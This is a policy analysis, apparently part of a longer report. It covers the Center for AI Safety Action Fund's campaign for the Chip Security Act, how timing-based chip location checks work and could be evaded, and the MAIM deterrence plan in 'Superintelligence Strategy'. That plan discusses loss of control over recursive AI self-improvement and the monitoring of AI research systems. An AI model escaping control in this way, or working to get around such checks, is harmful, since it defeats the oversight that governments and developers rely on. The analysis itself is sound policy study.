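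### Its positions before the chip campaign

There is much less public record of the Action Fund's federal positions in 2024 than of its work on SB 1047. Its website lists six statements, the earliest from 6 March 2025, and none endorses a federal bill from 2024. The earliest statement is about *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Hendrycks, the Action Fund's president, had just published with two co-authors.

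Twelve days later, the Action Fund announced that it had submitted recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The White House had asked the public what the plan should contain and received more than 10,000 responses. In the finished plan, released in July 2025, the administration directed officials to explore location verification, meaning technical checks on where AI chips are. The Action Fund has cited that passage ever since. There is little basis for crediting the Action Fund with it, though, because its submission was one of thousands and members of Congress had already introduced a bill on the subject before the plan came out.

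In April 2025, the Action Fund joined the American Science Acceleration Project, a coalition led by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat. The project aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the Action Fund promised to support "bold, responsible investments in AI, compute, and scientific infrastructure" and mentioned clean energy and biosecurity as problems that AI could help solve.

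This was a surprising coalition for an organisation formed two months after the extinction statement. Someone can consistently want faster medical research and fear superintelligence, but more compute for science is also more compute for AI, and the announcement addressed the danger only in general words such as "responsible" and "safe". Joining probably required little of the Action Fund and gave it something to discuss with two senators who are active on AI.

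### The Chip Security Act

The United States bars the sale of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the ban. They usually tell the exporter that the chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, then ship them on to China, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location checks and would profit from a law requiring them, although the paper cites federal prosecutions. The exporter has no technical way to find out where the chips ended up.

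Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version. The bill would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips remain where they are authorised to be, and to tell the government if they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It doesn't prescribe a technology. For data centres cut off from the internet, companies could instead audit or inventory the chips on site, or rely on certification by an American-headquartered firm that keeps secure control of them.

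The Action Fund opened its campaign on 24 September 2025 with an explainer, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. It published a point-by-point reply to the bill's critics on 10 December and formally endorsed the bill on 2 March 2026. The endorsement changed little, because the Action Fund had already stated its support in the December reply.

The Action Fund's best argument is the scale of the smuggling. Its explainer estimates that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. It also estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, makes only 200,000 AI chips a year. If both numbers are about right, smuggling gave China 70 per cent as many chips as Huawei makes in a year, and American chips are generally better. The Action Fund adds that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally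 in three months of 2025, a slightly slower pace than its 2024 estimate. Neither figure can be precise because the trade is hidden, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

Other parts of the explainer are weaker. To show that the Chinese military uses American chips, the Action Fund cites a US company that paid $140 million after pleading guilty in a case about missile simulations. But the explainer describes the product as "chip software", which a check on the location of chips would not have caught. The Action Fund also cites American chips found in Russian equipment in Ukraine, without saying whether they were AI chips, the only kind the bill covers. It adds that the chatbot made by the Chinese company DeepSeek denies the Uyghur genocide, which is unrelated to where any chip is.

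In its March 2026 endorsement, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund combined some of these points, writing that the chips smuggled in 2024 were "powering everything from PLA missile simulations to Uyghur surveillance systems". (The PLA is China's army.) The Action Fund may have had other evidence for the missile simulations, but the example it had given in September involved software.

All three pieces focus on China, smuggling and American competitiveness, and none mentions the danger of AI that escapes human control. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group with hawkish foreign policy views, makes much the same case as the AI safety group. It argues that China steals chips because it is behind, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot keep up.

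The bill was still pending in late March 2026, when FDD Action endorsed it. If it does not pass both houses before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### How to check where a chip is

The Action Fund recommends ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server estimates how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends the chip a random number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and how long the reply took.

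Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably a good deal closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the route adds delays of its own. A smuggler can make a chip answer late, but no trick can make a signal arrive sooner than light allows. (Signals travel faster through air than through glass. Over a direct radio link, the same 10 milliseconds would allow 1,500 kilometres, so a cautious inspector would use that figure.)

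Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a company in Singapore and keeps a server there. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond through fibre. If the chip responds in 10 milliseconds, it is not in Shenzhen. A response in 40 milliseconds proves very little, since the chip could be in Shenzhen or across the street on a congested network. The test is good at clearing honest customers, but those it doesn't clear need further checks.

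The Action Fund says the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A single server could establish that only if it were within 80 kilometres of the chip and received the answer within 0.8 milliseconds. Several servers can locate the chip more precisely, because each places it within a circle and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. Showing that a chip is outside China rarely requires this much precision, except near the border, as in northern Vietnam. But achieving such precision requires someone to run many trusted servers in the right places.

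The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler could copy the key into another device and leave that device in Singapore, the server would get prompt, correctly signed answers while the real chip worked in China. The Action Fund proposes to build on remote attestation, a feature modern AI chips already have that lets them prove their identity and settings to an outsider. Whether that is enough depends on how hard it is for a determined attacker who has the chip to extract the key.

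A simpler way to cheat is to switch the software off. The Action Fund stresses that the chip's owner would control the software and that the chip would keep working normally even if someone moved it. Those assurances are meant for legitimate customers, but they also mean that a smuggled chip could keep working with the software off. The exporter would at least learn that a customer's chips had stopped responding, and could refuse to sell that customer any more. So the system would probably be better at cutting off repeat smugglers than at making smuggled chips useless.

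### The chip industry's objections

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association with 80 member companies, opposed the bill in a letter to congressional leaders in September 2025. ITI (2025) argued that the bill would let Chinese chipmakers advertise their products as "tracking-free", forcing foreign buyers to choose between better American chips and Chinese ones that they might see as more private. The letter also criticised the GAIN AI Act, on export licences, and the Remote Access Security Act, on foreign use of American cloud computing. ITI preferred a larger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security and a study of location verification before any mandate.

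ITI and the Action Fund both cite the passage on location verification in the administration's AI Action Plan. ITI treats it as a call for a study, and the Action Fund treats it as support for the bill. ITI's reading is closer to the plan's wording, which was to "explore" the idea. But an official study and a bill that lets companies choose their own method differ less than the two sides suggest.

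On competition, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that exporters would be worse off without location checks. If officials can't tell which customers are honest, they must either block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, which pushes those countries towards Chinese suppliers, or let the smuggling continue. With location checks, they could approve more sales to trusted buyers. This makes sense, but the Action Fund points to nothing in the bill that would oblige officials to approve more exports. Chip companies would have to take on the burden of the checks without knowing whether officials would allow more sales in return.

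China's limited production also supports the Action Fund's case for now. Chinese demand for one Nvidia model, the H20, was an estimated 1.8 million chips a year, nine times Huawei's output. A Chinese company can't take many customers from Nvidia abroad if it can't supply its home market. ITI's warning is more persuasive in the longer term, because China plans to triple its production of AI chips.

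Nvidia's main public objection was about security. It said it wanted no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Action Fund replied that the bill forbids them, and quoted a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That answers the objection to the bill as written, but a foreign customer may still worry that a later Congress will ask for more once the reporting system exists.

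Critics also compared the plan to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read private messages. Security experts attacked it, and the government abandoned it. The comparison is weak because the Clipper Chip gave officials access to the content of messages, while a location check measures only how long a chip takes to answer and sends the result to a company. A rough location is also less revealing than data that operators already collect. The Action Fund points out that they record each chip's temperature and power use, which can show when a customer is training a model.

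Whether the technology is ready is harder to settle. Trade associations said it was untested and companies should first validate it "at a global deployment scale". The Action Fund called this a "Catch-22", arguing that the associations oppose deployment and then complain that nobody has deployed it. It also quoted Nvidia's statement that location verification by software is "technically feasible to develop", and said that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

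The Action Fund is right that nobody can test a system worldwide before anyone is allowed to use it. But it overstates its evidence when it calls location verification "proven technology". Nvidia said that someone could develop it, not that it is ready. A prototype shows that the timing works on a chip whose owner cooperates, but under the bill, verification has to work on chips whose owners are trying to cheat. Congress would learn much more from a trial with a few thousand exported chips and a team paid to defeat the checks than from either side's statements, and the trial need not take years.

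The Action Fund suspects that the industry's underlying motive is to protect its sales. It quotes David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Chip companies do earn money on smuggled chips, since someone buys the chips from them before they are smuggled. The companies' claims could still be true, but this incentive is a good reason to check them carefully.

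### State laws and slowing down

None of the Action Fund's six listed statements addresses two of the largest arguments in AI policy, though the group may have raised them in private meetings. The first is federal preemption, or whether national law should override state laws on AI. An attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI failed in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring it back, and President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework that December. The second is whether to slow AI development, which people debated widely in 2026.

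The Action Fund's silence on preemption is especially striking because in 2024 it helped lead the campaign for California's SB 1047, the best-known state AI bill in the country. A group that wanted California to regulate the largest models would presumably object if Congress took away the state's power to do so. The Action Fund may be staying silent because opposing preemption would set it against the White House while it needs Republican votes for the chip bill, and supporting preemption would look like a repudiation of SB 1047. It may also lack the staff to work on the issue, since its team page now lists only Krovi.

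### From "societal-scale risks" to American leadership

In its first tax return, for 2023, the Action Fund said its purpose was to promote federal and state policies that "reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", according to Intellispect. The Center's extinction statement also used the term "societal-scale risks", for pandemics and nuclear war. The Action Fund now describes itself on its website as working to "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and to guard the country against security threats that involve AI. The new description omits both the states and societal-scale risks.

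The date of the change is uncertain. Siviq shows that the return for 2024 still has the old wording, and Krovi signed it in November 2025, two months into the chip campaign. Organisations often copy such lines from one year's return to the next, so the wording is probably a poor guide to when the Action Fund changed its mind. Its April 2025 announcement on the science coalition already had the newer tone.

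The four policy priorities on the website show the same shift:

- US leadership in AI chip manufacturing
- compute security
- preventing malicious use of AI
- US leadership to advance global cooperation for safe and secure AI

None of them includes the central duties in SB 1047, such as safety plans, audits and limits on releasing dangerous models. The third and fourth could cover such rules, but the Action Fund's public campaign in Washington has not asked for anything similar. Its demands have changed along with its vocabulary. It wanted to restrain American AI developers in Sacramento, whereas in Washington it wants to restrain people who buy American chips illegally and put new duties on the companies that sell them.

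The most obvious explanation is that Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress in January 2025, and arguments about China work with members of both parties. The first eight House sponsors of the Chip Security Act were four Republicans and four Democrats. The Action Fund also had good reason to try a different argument because a Democratic governor had just vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk.

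But people around the two organisations were interested in chips before the Trump administration. In 2024, Jaan Tallinn's advisers proposed the grant to the Center for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Krovi had worked on the CHIPS and Science Act before he joined in 2023, which may be why chip manufacturing comes first on the list, although of the four, it has the least to do with safety. Hendrycks called for compute security in *Superintelligence Strategy*, as part of the paper's plan for nonproliferation, six months before the Action Fund's first piece on the bill.

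Someone who fears superintelligence can also have sincere reasons to want chips tracked. Training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of chips, so any future limit on that training, whether national or set by treaty, would require governments to know where the chips are. Others with the same fear have reached similar conclusions. One federal lobbying disclosure from 2026 mentions extreme risks from "uncontrolled superintelligence" and then lists nine bills, all but one of them about chips, export controls or the agency that enforces them. The Action Fund, by contrast, doesn't mention the danger when it argues for the Chip Security Act.

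Most likely, the Action Fund's leaders already believed in controlling chips, and the politics of 2025 persuaded them to make the case in terms of national strength. But in the website's appeal for donations, further down the same page as the line about American leadership, they still ask supporters to help "reduce global-scale risk from artificial intelligence".

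## What does "Superintelligence Strategy" propose?

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan for how the great powers should handle the race towards superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that countries trying to dominate the world by building such a system should expect rivals to sabotage the project, and that the threat of sabotage can deter them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They also want governments to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

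### The authors and their timing

Hendrycks's Action Fund soon urged policymakers to adopt the plan. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and is well known in national security circles. Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and also did research with the Center. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* introduced the strategy alongside a benchmark of AI honesty that the Center and Scale AI had built together.

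Three months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and gave Wang a leading role in its AI work. He is now Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026). "Superintelligence Strategy" had warned that powerful corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" with the eventual aim of superintelligence, and Wang now appears to run one of them.

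Hendrycks explained the paper's timing in a podcast interview later that March, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). AI systems trained to reason were improving quickly at programming and science, and he expected officials to start taking AI much more seriously, perhaps within months. He wanted there to be "something lying around" when they did. China had also nearly caught up with the United States, which he thought had undermined the previous year's leading proposal, an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first.

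In the interview, which took place less than six months after the veto of SB 1047, Hendrycks also said that most of the reduction in risk would come from relations between the United States, China and Russia. He argued that competition largely determines what AI companies do, so pressing them to publish more safety research achieves little, and campaigners should press governments instead. He still saw some use for basic domestic rules, such as making companies report their models' capabilities to the government.

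"Superintelligence Strategy" says that managing AI risk "is not primarily a technical challenge". It classes training a model to refuse harmful requests as a "tame" problem, because researchers can define success and test for it. Getting countries to agree on limits, or to signal their intentions clearly, is a "wicked" problem with no clean solution. This position is notable because the paper was co-written by the head of the Center for AI Safety, a charity whose main product is technical research.

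### Why a rival's superintelligence would be a threat

The argument of "Superintelligence Strategy" depends on the difference between a **strategic monopoly** and **subnuclear dominance**. A strategic monopoly is one state's lasting dominance over all others, gained through AI, so that it would no longer have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with subnuclear dominance could win almost any conventional or cyber conflict but would still have to fear those weapons.

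That would require a way around nuclear retaliation. Nuclear powers deter attack by keeping some weapons that an enemy could not destroy first, chiefly on submarines and mobile launchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that advanced AI might help a state find those weapons, or build missile defences good enough to stop them. It does not show that either is feasible. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that accompanied the paper, Hendrycks called undermining nuclear deterrence "a high bar". But the argument requires only that rivals fear it could happen. A superintelligence would speed up all weapons research, so a government could dismiss that fear only if it were very confident that no such breakthrough was left to find.

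A state could get there through an **intelligence recursion**. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later essay by Hendrycks and Center researcher Adam Khoja (2025), defines this as "fully autonomous AI research and development", in which AI systems build their successors. People no longer direct the work, as they do when they use AI as an assistant.

In an example Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues, OpenAI has about 200 researchers and builds an AI that can do their job. It then makes 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed, which is equivalent to 10 million researchers, or 50,000 times the original staff. AI research also takes experiments, and the copies would compete for the same chips, so progress would speed up by less than 50,000 times. But even a small fraction of that speed-up could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could never close. A recursion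 could therefore lead to a strategic monopoly even if the leading countries started out almost level.

People could also lose control of a recursion, because they would have little time to check each new system before it designed the next. Wang returned to this danger in November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI. According to Lichtenberg, Wang wrote that the models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". When critics in effect asked why he was building it, he replied that this path was "not inevitable". He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to serve customers rather than self-improving AI.

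### How the threat of sabotage would work

The case for deterrence has four steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the rival can control it.
2. States will act to prevent this rather than wait for it.
3. Large AI projects are easy to find and disrupt.
4. A bid for a strategic monopoly therefore invites sabotage, and a state that expects sabotage has good reason not to make the bid.

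"Superintelligence Strategy" opens with its most original argument. A state that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, including its allies, while a state that keeps control has its rivals at its mercy. Those rivals don't need to settle the long-running debate over whether people can control superintelligence, because they are in danger either way. This argument brings together people who worry about runaway AI and people who worry about China, who often disagree about what to do.

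Hendrycks and colleagues cite the early nuclear age as evidence that states would act. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These examples show that people contemplate drastic action when a rival is about to become much stronger, but neither attack took place, and both countries built the bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a better example, Iran's nuclear programme, against which the United States did use force, though Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

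"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states could find and disrupt a rival's AI project. The largest datacentres are enormous, give off a lot of heat and show up on satellite images, and their chips come from a fragile supply chain. Security at most AI companies is lax, and foreign intelligence services would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared into a secret compound.

A state could try to protect its project by building underground. "Superintelligence Strategy" estimates that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary datacentre and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Expanding the site later to hold ten times as many chips would also be very hard. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, or threaten something else the state valued. The paper concludes that no state can reliably protect such a project at present.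 However, a government that believed the project would bring it world dominance might accept the cost and delay.

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM's threat therefore works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. A government deciding whether to fund a project needs to know only that somebody would probably disable it.

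If the threat works, it will mainly delay superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the resulting stalemate will also prevent many of the ways people could lose control of it. Other writers doubt that the stalemate would be stable. One is the journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed Hendrycks about the paper (Wright, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*) and thinks governments are too bad at judging what their rivals find threatening for it to last.

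### The strategies it rejects

Hendrycks and colleagues consider three other strategies and reject them all.

The hands-off strategy would place no restrictions on AI developers, models or chips. "Superintelligence Strategy" says its supporters believe that safety testing would let China win, that the United States should sell chips to anyone who can pay, and that publishing powerful models is harmless because AI helps defenders more than attackers. The paper calls this "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy" for national security because it would arm both rivals and terrorists. This description of the supporters is close to a caricature. Many people who oppose testing rules also support controls on chip exports to China, so the paper's objections apply to them only in part.

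Under a voluntary moratorium, developers would stop work on AI, either immediately or when tests found a dangerous ability such as advanced hacking. "Superintelligence Strategy" objects that armed forces want abilities like hacking. Without a way to check on each other, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and both would carry on.

Like a moratorium, MAIM would halt the most dangerous work. "Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a moratorium because it relies on promises, and proposes relying on spying and the threat of sabotage instead. The paper therefore disagrees with supporters of a pause mainly about how to enforce it. It disagrees even less with those who want a treaty with inspections, since it also calls for inspections and predicts that the threat of sabotage will make states accept them.

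"Superintelligence Strategy" directs most of its criticism at the monopoly strategy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The paper describes such a programme as a guarded compound in the desert, with the government directing chips to it under emergency powers. It argues that China would see the compound from space and would not wait to find out whether the Americans intended to rule the world or were about to lose control of their AI. It adds that a large share of the top researchers the project needed would be Chinese nationals.

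"Superintelligence Strategy" uses a branching diagram to show the possible results of an American project to build superintelligence, and most of the branches end badly. Even in a mild case, where China does not sabotage the project and the Americans keep control but never reach superintelligence, China treats the attempt as a grave provocation. The United States would then have caused a crisis and gained very little.

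"Superintelligence Strategy" says much less about an international version of the monopoly strategy, a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. It notes that this idea has attracted less interest from policymakers, but that is not a reason to think it would fail. The idea also partly resembles how the paper's authors hope the standoff will end.

### The ladder of escalation

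A state that wanted to stop a rival's project would have options of increasing severity. The authors arrange them as a ladder:

- espionage
- covert sabotage
- overt cyberattack
- physical attack on datacentres or their power supply
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

The ladder lets states signal before they use force. A government that detects a mild response learns that its rival objects and may go further, while there is still time to negotiate. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary", and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that they would be "pretty needless". But the willingness to carry them out is part of the threat, because a state that could tolerate every milder response would otherwise have little reason to stop.

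### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that keeping the standoff stable will take work. They borrow several methods that the United States and the Soviet Union developed over decades to avoid an accidental nuclear war.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states first make their thresholds clear. Each side should know roughly what the other would do and what would provoke it, so that nobody mistakes sabotage of an AI project for the start of a war. The paper identifies intelligence recursion as worth deterring, and Hendrycks and Khoja later call it a useful red line. They reject artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a threshold because the term is too vague. They also think some ambiguity helps. For example, the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has wanted to test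 the limit.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes that governments build large datacentres in remote places, just as the nuclear powers put missile silos far from major cities so that a strike on the silos would kill fewer people. Hendrycks mentioned power stations in particular to Frazier and colleagues. If a datacentre shares its power station with a city, an attack on the project also cuts off the city's electricity, and the response is likely to be much angrier.

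Inspection would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Most datacentres run everyday services, and a government that cannot tell what a datacentre is for may attack the wrong one. "Superintelligence Strategy" compares inspection to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. It expects the threat of sabotage to encourage openness, since a state without a dangerous project can protect its datacentres by showing what they do.

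Inspectors might also steal secrets, which is a serious obstacle when they are inspecting software. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests having an AI system examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the rules, whereas a human inspector would leave knowing far more. In the post that accompanied the paper, Hendrycks described this report as a "single-bit" signal, a yes or a no. The paper admits that the idea is speculative, and both sides would first have to trust the inspecting AI, which the other might have tampered with.

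"Superintelligence Strategy" advises states not to make their largest AI projects invulnerable to attack. The advice is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. If one side could block a counterattack, it might be tempted to strike first, so each was safer if it stayed exposed. Similarly, a state that buried its datacentres would look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance, and its rivals might attack before the work was finished. Even a rumour of such building could cause alarm, so the paper recommends formal agreements against it.

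This applies to computer security as well. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks advises AI companies to focus on protecting against terrorists and insiders, and to give lower priority to keeping out a superpower's intelligence services. Keeping those services out would take years, might require companies to dismiss many of their foreign researchers, and would leave rivals guessing about what the companies were building. A company that followed his advice would therefore leave its most valuable work partly open to Chinese intelligence, which he regards as stabilising. It is hard to imagine the Action Fund presenting this to Congress in its current language about American leadership.

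### What is already true and what the authors want

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims that readers have often confused. The descriptive claim is that the threat of sabotage will stop a state from building superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that such a standoff is the safest likely path, so people should try to bring it about. Someone could accept either claim without the other. A general might expect sabotage but want the United States to prepare to withstand it, while a peace campaigner might like the idea of mutual restraint but doubt that it will happen.

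Hendrycks and colleagues defend both claims, but they are inconsistent about the first. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the situation of the AI superpowers. In the executive summary, the superpowers are "already approaching" something similar, and in the introduction, MAIM "could emerge". Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later". He did not think China had noticed the idea yet.

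The weaker versions are easier to defend. American and Chinese AI projects were probably vulnerable to sabotage in March 2025, but a threat deters a government only if the government believes it. Hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing was treating superintelligence as a reason for sabotage at the time. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja made a more careful claim. They described the default as "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states would lash out without agreed rules, and presented MAIM as something governments could build from there with the right measures.

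A reader who promoted Hendrycks's post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, admired its candour but complained that the paper framed things its authors wanted as "inevitable to happen". That is a fair criticism of the abstract. However, predictions about deterrence can be partly self-fulfilling. If enough officials read that a race to superintelligence will provoke sabotage, some will plan for it and others will become more cautious about racing.

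The authors deny that they are advocating attacks, and the paper supports this, since its goal is a standoff in which nobody needs to attack. But they want states to get better at spying on and disrupting each other's AI projects, because a threat that states could not carry out would not deter anyone.

### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to buy time and do not mean it to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of "some years". During that time, any state that wanted the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to open its projects to inspection, because its rivals would be less likely to sabotage work they could see. Spying and threats would gradually give way to agreed checks, and perhaps to an off-switch that several states could use.

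"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes with a scenario in which AI makes countries richer in the meantime and relations between them improve. States might then attempt an intelligence recursion together. It would proceed slowly, with several countries supervising it, little tolerance for risk, and an agreement on how to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that this would be "much later on".

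"Superintelligence Strategy" does not rule out superintelligence. It opposes one country rushing to build it alone, but leaves open whether humanity should choose to build it at all. People who want a permanent ban could support the standoff, but not an ending in which humanity builds superintelligence. That ending would also require the great powers to cooperate on a highly consequential technology after years of threatening to sabotage each other's work. The paper argues that threats can lead to cooperation, much as the nuclear powers agreed to arms control only once each could destroy the other.

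### Keeping AI from terrorists

Deterrence works on governments because they have something to lose and usually want to survive. It may not work on terrorist groups, so for them Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting capabilities rather than intentions. They worry most about AI that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Their nonproliferation plan covers chips, the models trained on them, and the use of those models.

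For **compute security**, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned resale, though companies with a good record could earn exemptions. Chips could also have built-in security features, including the kind of location check that the Action Fund later promoted.

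The comparison with uranium depends on the importance of compute. "Superintelligence Strategy" cites analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. That is good evidence that a group without many chips can't train a leading model. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so such a group might still be able to use one. Controls on chips would therefore do little good if terrorists could get hold of the model itself.

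**Information security** protects a model's weights and sensitive research from theft and leaks. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends security strong enough to stop a terrorist or a disgruntled employee, but this is hard to reconcile with its advice that states leave projects open to rivals and not rush to shut out a superpower. In theory states could do both, because a superpower's intelligence service has far greater resources than a terrorist group. In practice, a model that a government steals could leak again from that government.

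**AI security** covers safeguards in the models themselves, so that a company's own customers can't use them to cause a catastrophe. "Superintelligence Strategy" compares this to how companies that make DNA to order screen requests for known pathogens. AI security also includes monitoring and controlling AI systems that do AI research, to protect against a loss of control. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that testing a model for malicious uses takes about a week and that the main safeguards are easy to add. He was speaking as an adviser to xAI, which gave him direct experience of the work and perhaps a reason to describe it as manageable.

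The Action Fund has taken up compute security more than any other part of the plan, but its campaign is about China. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks wrote that "Superintelligence Strategy" concentrated on keeping chips from rogue states and groups outside any government's control. Denying chips to powerful nations was "worth considering" but not the focus. He thought the great powers could cooperate to keep chips from rogue actors, just as the United States benefits when Russia knows where its own nuclear material is.

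The two positions are compatible. A system that could trace chips headed to a terrorist group could also trace chips headed to China, and Wright notes that all three authors support the American restrictions on sales to China.

### Strengthening the economy and the armed forces

The last part of the strategy is competitiveness. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he expected the United States and China to keep competing and wanted to steer that competition towards safer areas, such as robots, drones and chip-making. "Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that the number of AI chips a country has may come to define its power, because many AI agents together could do the work of a skilled workforce.

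Competing in AI creates some tension with deterrence. The chips that run a country's offices and factories could also run an intelligence recursion, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A country that pulled far ahead could therefore alarm its rivals without ever trying to build superintelligence. Inspection would help by showing what the chips were doing, but a large gap in economic or military power would still worry rivals.

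The most urgent recommendation in "Superintelligence Strategy" is to make AI chips in the United States. Hendrycks said in the interview that the United States and its allies account for more than 90 per cent of the value added in the AI chip supply chain, but the chain ends in Taiwan. China claims the island, and he cited forecasters who put the chance of an invasion this decade at 20 per cent or more. An invasion or blockade could wipe out America's main advantage over China in AI. He was unimpressed by the CHIPS and Science Act, which Krovi of the Action Fund had worked on, saying that much of its money went to Intel, which "doesn't even make serious AI chips". "Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes making it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate.

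*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that armed forces will need AI-enabled weapons, including domestically made drones, and will increasingly need AI in command and control, the systems through which commanders gather information and give orders. It says people should keep meaningful control of those systems. Hendrycks made these recommendations two years after the extinction statement.

The legal proposals are closer to SB 1047. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, should follow the spirit of existing law. Hendrycks suggested in the interview that an agent should meet the standard of a "reasonable person", as in negligence law. An agent that manages a person's affairs would also owe that person loyalty, as a lawyer or trustee does. He expected companies to resist responsibility for what customers tell their agents to do.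 If the courts held them responsible anyway, they would have to watch their agents more closely and perhaps buy insurance, which would raise prices and slow adoption a little. He thought long-term economic stability was worth those effects.

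## Would the threat of sabotage keep states from racing to superintelligence?

The threat of sabotage probably wouldn't keep states from racing by itself. It would deter a government only if that government believed its rivals would find out, would dare to act, and would do enough damage to make the attempt fail. Critics of "Superintelligence Strategy" doubt all three. Most of them agree that a superintelligence under one country's control would alarm the others, but they don't think the alarm would lead to a stable standoff.

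Three critiques appeared within six weeks of the paper. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, wrote the commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compared MAIM point by point with nuclear deterrence. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checked MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI does not object in principle to threatening datacentres. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that countries which agree to a moratorium on advanced AI should be willing to bomb a rogue datacentre.

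Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine that the Center funds and Hendrycks edits. The magazine had published a thorough critique of MAIM a month earlier.

### A worked example

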